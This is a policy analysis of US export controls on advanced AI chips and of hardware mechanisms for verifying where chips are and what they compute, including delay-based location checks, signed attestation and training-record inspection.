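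Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In 2022 BIS had treated sales of chips this powerful as a danger to limit, but now it also saw them as a way to support American industry. The 2026 rule combines the two views awkwardly. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s it will use in China, but still faces a presumption of denial if it wants to put them in a data centre in another country.

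### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could also use American chips without owning them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as Chinese customers rented computing power from data centres there. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention chips in Malaysia that a Chinese customer used over the internet.

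Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share their work, and covers chips already installed. Data centres that exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Operators are also expected to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

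The limit equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is small by the standards of leading developers, but still useful. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 750 chips of similar speed could repeat that training in about five months. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with the same efficiency would take about 15 months, and the model would probably be out of date by then. The limit therefore allows research and modest models but makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips without a licence.

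The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as preventing customers from getting around existing restrictions. BIS already had this aim, but it had previously controlled only the movement of goods and was now also controlling a service.

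Lawyers question whether BIS has clear authority to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have granted this authority, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. Yet BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. The announcement was also unusual in stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

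### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for decades.

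- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, a licence to sell advanced chips to an adversary. As Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, described it in April, it would also ban sales of anything more powerful than the H200, and of new chips designed to fall just below the limits.
- The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. The version in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* would ban sales to China of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. It would also restrict repairs, which Dutch and Japanese companies may still do in Chinese factories.
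- The Chip Security Act targets smuggling and would require ways to track exported chips.

The first two bills would change who can alter chip controls as much as what the controls cover. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that presidents have so far been able to change chip controls as they liked, but a future president could not undo the MATCH Act alone. The White House has helped to revise the bills but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support in Congress has shifted quickly. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority access to advanced chips.

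### Four aims that call for different policies

The official aim of the controls since 2022 has been to slow China's military. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200 sales would help China with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare and autonomous drones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued on CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips, because the United States could cut off the supply at any time. But the military could still benefit from models that civilian companies train on those chips. BIS has argued since 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it hard to tell which buyers are harmless. If so, the controls have to cover civilian buyers too, although they still may not stop an army from getting the few thousand chips it needs for its most important work.

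Others want to preserve America's commercial lead. When the remote access rule came out, Representative John Moolenaar said that it would strengthen national security and help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). But a commercial lead is also the main argument for selling chips to China. If the lead that matters is in AI models, the United States should deny Chinese developers chips. If it is in chips, the United States should let Nvidia sell to them, because Nvidia needs customers and Chinese developers who depend on its products and software have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. Moolenaar and Kessler can therefore both appeal to American leadership while supporting opposite policies on the H200.

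The third aim, gaining time for safety research, comes mostly from outside government. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that chip controls could give democracies a lead, and that they could use part of it to make sure they understand their models. The controls gain time for safety only if American companies use some of the lead to slow down, rather than using all of it to build more powerful models sooner. The lead would also have to be long enough, since a six-month pause would use up most of a seven-month lead. Critics add that controls may make China less willing to cooperate on safety, though the American and Chinese governments announced talks on AI in 2026 while the controls were in force.

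Finally, governments can use controls as leverage in negotiations. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to allow H20 sales to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. This use requires that the government be able to lift the controls, which the bills before Congress would make harder. Controls that officials might trade away at any time are also a poor way to slow a rival's military development or to gain a predictable number of months for safety research.

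### Evidence on the effects

The effects of the controls are hard to measure because nobody knows how China's AI industry would have developed without them. Most of the evidence covers only one step between the controls and their effect on the industry, such as how many chips Chinese companies have, and it often comes from people with a stake in the answer.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers, using public information. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined computing performance and China about 15 per cent. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose machines with restricted chips. The figures also assign each computer to the country where it is located, so one in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company does not count as Chinese.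 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for the company than money.

Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because they worked from reported cases and other indirect evidence. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. The Justice Department's case later that year makes his claim hard to believe, but the $160 million in that case would buy only several thousand chips, so it doesn't confirm the central estimate.

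The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on how it is measured. In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that China had lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023, based on when each country's models first reached the same score on its index of many benchmarks. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate was similar. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On that measure, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This could understate the gap on difficult work, because people may have trouble telling good answers apart on everyday questions.

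Neither method can show how much of the gap is due to chip controls. American companies also have more money, and Chinese companies save effort by copying and distilling American models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which the first rule allowed. Although people often cite V3 as proof that the controls failed, it is better evidence that the rule's technical limit was badly set than of what happens when a Chinese developer cannot get fast chips at all.

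Experts disagree most sharply over China's own chip production. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, puts Huawei's shipments within China at more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. It gives no source for these figures. Both 2025 figures could be true if Huawei was using up a stockpile. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million processors that ended up with Huawei despite the controls.

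The number of chips is a poor guide to their combined power, however. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the total computing power that Huawei and Nvidia were producing, using Huawei's published plans and estimates of its output. He concluded that Huawei was producing about 5 per cent as much as Nvidia, and that this figure would fall to 2 per cent by 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved. McGuire supports tighter controls and has backed the MATCH Act, so his measure favours his own position, as the former congressman's favours the opposite one. Total computing power is still the better guide to how many large models a country can train, while shipments are more relevant to whether Huawei is winning customers.

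### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Opponents mainly argue that export controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. A former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles now regrets it. Foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American export rules, which hurt the US satellite industry. On this view, every restriction on Nvidia gives Huawei more customers and research money, and leaves Nvidia with less of both.

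The comparison with satellites is useful but incomplete, because European companies could already build good satellites, whereas Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that China has no domestic equivalent of advanced deep ultraviolet machines for volume production. Controls on equipment therefore do much to keep Huawei from replacing Nvidia, and controls on chips alone would be easier to defeat. When Congress relaxed the satellite rules in 2012, it kept the ban on exports to China, so it evidently did not conclude that selling to China would have been better.

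The argument also depends on China being willing to keep buying American chips. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but Esposito and Sergi write that Beijing was expected to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there by late 2026. This seriously weakens the claim that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. Opponents of the controls can fairly reply that years of American restrictions gave Beijing its reason to prefer Huawei. If so, imposing the controls may have been a mistake, but loosening them now might not win the market back.

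Other objections are that the rules are too complex and that they harm companies and friendly countries. After the first rule, companies told BIS that only a few specialists could understand it and that cautious firms would refuse legal sales. BIS disagreed but simplified the technical test. When companies asked for more notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Holland & Knight warns that the November 2026 rule will immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers who don't already have American approval, because they cannot qualify under one of its exceptions. Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule faced a similar complaint that limits on friendly countries would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers.

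### What is settled, and for whom

Chip controls do well on adoption in law, one of the five questions for judging a research agenda. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exported goods, and the bureau can issue rules without the usual notice and comment. Officials, companies and lawyers also share a technical vocabulary. Supporters and opponents of selling the H200 both describe it by its TPP, which a testing laboratory can check. BIS's legal authority is less secure where it has extended its controls from goods to services, and a court could limit that authority.

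The agreement does not cover how to measure success. Someone who wants to slow China's military would ask which laboratories have the chips, while someone who wants time for safety work would ask how far behind Chinese developers are and what American developers are doing with their lead. A trade negotiator might count lifting the controls in exchange for magnets as a success. Better data on smuggling or Huawei's output would help all of them, but would not settle whether allowing H200 sales in January 2026 was a mistake.

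## Using chips to verify compliance

Regulators have no independent way to check how much compute a developer used to train a model, and export officials often lose track of a chip after its first sale. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which build checks or limits into a chip or data centre, could help with both problems. They are the least settled part of compute policy. Nvidia already offers a rough check of where its chips are, but nobody has built a reliable way to prove what thousands of chips have been computing.

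### Checking location by signal delay

A chip could report its position by GPS, but researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends timing messages instead:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
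3. The landmark checks the signature, to confirm which chip replied, and halves the round-trip time.
4. It multiplies this one-way time by the speed of light in optical fibre to get the greatest possible distance.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and about two-thirds as fast in fibre, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. So:

greatest distance in kilometres = 200 × one-way time in milliseconds

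IAPS gives an example with real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo replies in 4.665 milliseconds, so it is at most 933 kilometres away and can't plausibly be in China. A chip that a Japanese buyer has secretly resold to a company in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 kilometres away. That gives investigators a reason to check where the chip is, but doesn't prove that it is in China.

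A smuggler gains nothing by delaying the reply, since that only widens the circle. Speeding it up is difficult. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so even a straight fibre would take 6.8 milliseconds, and the circle would still include Shanghai. A radio or laser link could be faster, because light travels faster through air than through glass. The verifier could allow for this by assuming a speed of 300 kilometres per millisecond, but then the circle for the honest chip in Tokyo would extend up to 1,400 kilometres and include parts of China. IAPS thinks this stricter version might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time.

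The method also assumes that the key stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract it, and a device in Tokyo could then pose as a chip in Shanghai. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead, which worked up to 100 per cent of the time in small tests. An attacker could also take over the landmarks. The check can't find chips that are switched off or in transit, and it can't show who is renting a chip.

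### Signed reports from secure hardware

Secure hardware can report on a chip's condition and, in principle, on its work. Nvidia describes a basic version in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. Software on the server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered.

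*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious version. The developer declares whether each job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which parts of memory hold the model and its data. The hardware then issues a signed certificate for the job. If the chips also counted their operations, a regulator could add up the totals. For example, if 10,000 chips each counted 8 × 10^20 operations, the total would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold.

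All this assumes that the manufacturer is honest, the key stays secret and no certificate goes missing. An attacker might work out the key from tiny changes in power use, disrupt a check with a sudden change in voltage, or plant a backdoor at the factory. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, secure modes on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands.

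### Inspecting training records

Training records can show how a developer made a particular model. In a scheme by Yonadav Shavit that Ansari describes, firmware regularly saves a snapshot of the model and computes its hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. Inspectors pick stretches of training at random, rerun each from its starting snapshot on a cluster that both sides trust, and check that the result matches the next saved snapshot.

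Verifiers need to rerun only a small part of the computation. If a developer has falsified 1 per cent of the stretches, rerunning 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). For a run with 10,000 stretches, this takes 3 per cent of the original compute.

A successful check is evidence that the declared process produced the declared model. This evidence depends on false records failing the rerun, which no existing scheme has been proven to ensure. Reruns on different hardware rarely give exactly the same numbers, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit. The records also contain no information about a second model trained on undeclared chips.

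*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using separate devices to record the traffic in and out of an AI cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. It, too, does not cover undeclared chips.

### Which mechanisms are ready?

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the published proposals in April 2026, sorted them into 20 mechanisms, and grouped the mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Some mechanisms appear in two groups because an easy version is further along than a secure one.

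| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' usage records; classifying cooperative customers' workloads; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing based on developers' own reports |
| Near-term | Classifying workloads despite evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registry | Signed reports from existing commercial hardware | Networking limits outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
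| Requires R&D | Operation counters on the chip | Secure-hardware proof of workloads; proof of training; sealed processors that vouch for a chip's work; signed reports that withstand a hostile owner | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Networking limits on the chip; remote disablement that other states would accept |

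The ratings are one person's reading of the literature. They fit reasonably well with those in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald call on-site inspections established and delay-based location checks novel, but expect both to be highly effective.

Tamper-proofing is inadequate mainly in the mechanisms that require R&D, because they have to work inside a chip whose owner may want to defeat them. Ansari compares three designs for counting operations:

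- Existing performance counters would be the cheapest option, but engineers built them for debugging and firmware can reach them.
- Thousands of tiny security blocks could be spread across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up only 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, but Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for proper defences.
- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect but would create a single point of failure. Its designers accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

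Off-switches and secure-hardware proofs have similar weaknesses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

Ansari argues that chips need only show evidence of tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections. A state laboratory could open and modify a few chips, but probably not thousands. This standard is sensible for attacks on individual chips, but it helps less against a backdoor inserted at the factory, which could affect a whole production run without leaving signs of tampering on any one chip.

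*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) had already listed many of these gaps. Its unsolved problems include verifying where chips are and what they are running, proving how a developer trained a model, making hardware resistant to tampering, and enforcing limits on hardware use. Since then, verifying chip location has moved furthest towards practical use. The remaining gaps may help explain why specialists in O'Brien's survey disagreed so much about hardware monitoring.

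### What companies and lawmakers have done

Nvidia announced its monitoring software as an optional service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location for US audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

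It covers more than 100,000 chips, perhaps half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia offers the signed integrity reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the older H200, whose export has been much debated, doesn't have them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply.

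The main bill on chip location is the Chip Security Act, one of the three due to go into the annual defence bill. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

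The mechanism in the bill could be a periodic inspection instead of a signal from the chip, although the bill is known as a tracking law. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme that used dummy servers with copied serial-number labels to fool inspectors. Requiring a signed reply from a running chip would have exposed the dummies, which is a good argument for combining inspections with signals from the chip. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at random to deliver a particular chip to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours.

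The bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Ansari thinks the technology needed for this still requires research.

### Objections from industry and buyers

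In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing. Nvidia's own product has since removed much of the feasibility objection, but it doesn't show how well location checks withstand a determined smuggler.

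Critics fear that any channel for checking a chip could also let in hackers or a foreign government. Nvidia has denied that its chips contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies to critics that location checks would need only a software update to existing security features. This is fairly convincing for checks that work by timing a message, but it doesn't apply to remote disablement, because anyone who stole the controls could shut down data centres.

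The strength of the privacy objection also depends on the mechanism. A company that proves its chips are in Japan reveals very little, and under the bill companies would supply the proof themselves. Reports on workloads could expose customers' data or a developer's methods. Secure hardware could in theory release only a total or a yes-or-no answer, but Ansari thinks stronger privacy will always mean less certainty.

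Chipmakers also worry about sales. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill could bring Nvidia new compliance costs, and foreign buyers may prefer chips that no American company can track. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American calls for tracking. Supporters reply that trusted tracking could increase sales. According to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025), such tracking would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. That benefit depends on officials relaxing the rules, but in November 2026 they tightened them for several countries.

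### Why a treaty would need verification

Governments are unlikely to limit their own AI development unless they can tell whether rivals are doing the same. An agreement on training compute would therefore need a way to check chips in countries that distrust each other. Ansari finds that several of the mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as on-chip counters and proof of training, are also among the least mature. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so work begun in 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2034. Under Ansari's pessimistic estimate, chip manufacturing will be too dispersed by 2032 for governments to impose these mechanisms. Physical inspection, however, is both ready and well suited to a treaty.

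Nvidia's system as it stands would also be a poor basis for a treaty, because China would have to trust an American company's keys and servers. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese system.

Even perfect mechanisms on declared chips would miss hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they concentrate on controlling monitored chips and pay less attention to finding the rest. Epoch AI, which had looked only for large sites, had located just 15 per cent of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites may miss data centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power some 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips could carry out 10^25 operations in about a month.

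Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they focused on the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme.

### What would show that a mechanism is ready?

A convincing demonstration would be a blind trial against people trying to cheat. An independent team would get several months, a realistic budget and physical control of a large cluster, and would try to hide forbidden training among permitted jobs. The verifiers would not know when, or whether, the team was cheating, and both sides would agree beforehand on acceptable rates of missed violations and false alarms.

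Existing tests fall well short of this. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer. It reports measurements of the electric current in H200 chips, including during training episodes hidden in declared inference. The next step would be to let the cheating team adapt to the detector, on a cluster of realistic size.

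The trial would need many attempts. If a mechanism caught all 59 hidden runs in a trial, the verifiers could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of runs hidden in similar ways. False alarms matter just as much. If a location check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 compliant chips, investigators would have to look into 1,000 false alarms. For a treaty, engineers from each country would have to attack the mechanism themselves, since neither government is likely to accept the other's word that it is secure.
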